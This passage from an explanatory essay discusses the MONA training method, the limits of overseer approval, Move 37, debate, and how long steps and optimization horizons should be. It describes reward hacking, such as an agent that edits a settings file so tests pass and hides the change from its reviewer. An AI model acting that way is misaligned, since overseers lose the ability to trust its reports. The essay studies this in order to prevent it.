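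Farquhar and colleagues have partial answers. The overseer has some of the context because it sees the history of the attempt, and the agent can explain why a step would help. The overseer can also spend weeks on research or consult other AI systems during training before giving approval. And many mistakes do little harm. If the agent is booking a restaurant and the overseer wrongly approves of a click on the menu, the agent can go back and click on the booking link, finishing the task a little less efficiently.

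The restaurant example works because anyone can see what the next page is and how to recover. In the aircraft project, the overseer might not notice a missing question until much later. Explanations would help there, but the agent could then optimize those too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting the agent argue for its action can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

The hardest case is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because a human overseer could not have foreseen its advantage.

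Experts might approve of such a move if the agent could explain its reasons in terms they understand. But some versions of the method would deliberately rule the move out. In one proposal from the discussion of MONA, two AI systems debate which of two reasoning steps is better, and a person chooses one of the steps. The person is supposed to prefer several steps they can understand to one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct, so the goal depends partly on what the person can understand.

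Go needs no such protection, because the rules define winning exactly and a program can simulate complete games. A designer can base approval on simulated results, or use ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving up anything. The loss matters more in work such as drug research or engineering, where a strange proposal might be a discovery but the available measure of success might have a loophole, so the overseer must either reject some good ideas or trust the measure.

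### How long a step should be

A designer can give the agent more freedom by making each step longer. Approval still comes from the overseer, who judges a larger piece of work at once and does not need to approve of each action within it.

In the repair job, a reviewer could score all 50 actions separately or in five stretches of ten. The reviewer can tell little from a single action, such as opening a file, and has to guess where it leads. A stretch of ten might end with a diagnosis and a short program that reproduces the fault. The agent could have tried several odd ideas along the way and dropped those that failed. An unusual method would only have to make sense to the reviewer by the end of the stretch.

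The same freedom lets the agent complete a hack within one step. In a step of ten actions, the agent can change the settings file, run the tests and present a passing result. If the reviewer does not notice the change, training reinforces the whole sequence. A longer step also gives the reviewer more to check and the agent more ways to hide something.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that the overseer can still judge accurately. They think most tasks have a natural starting point, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. For an agent that uses a computer, one of the researchers suggests perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks, before each review.

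Lengthening the optimization horizon has a similar effect but is harder to analyse. With a horizon of several short steps, rewards beyond it never directly reinforce the present action. But they influence how the agent will act in the later steps, which changes what the present action earns within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less harmful than ordinary training, but find its effects hard to predict.

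In Karnofsky's version of the idea, the AI thinks at length before it proposes each action. This leaves plenty of room for invention while limiting the harm that a single action can do. But the reviewer still has to judge the proposal without having followed the thinking behind it, so Byrnes's objections about missing context remain.

If a very capable agent must work in shorter steps to limit the harm, the overseer has to judge each step by consequences that lie many more steps ahead.
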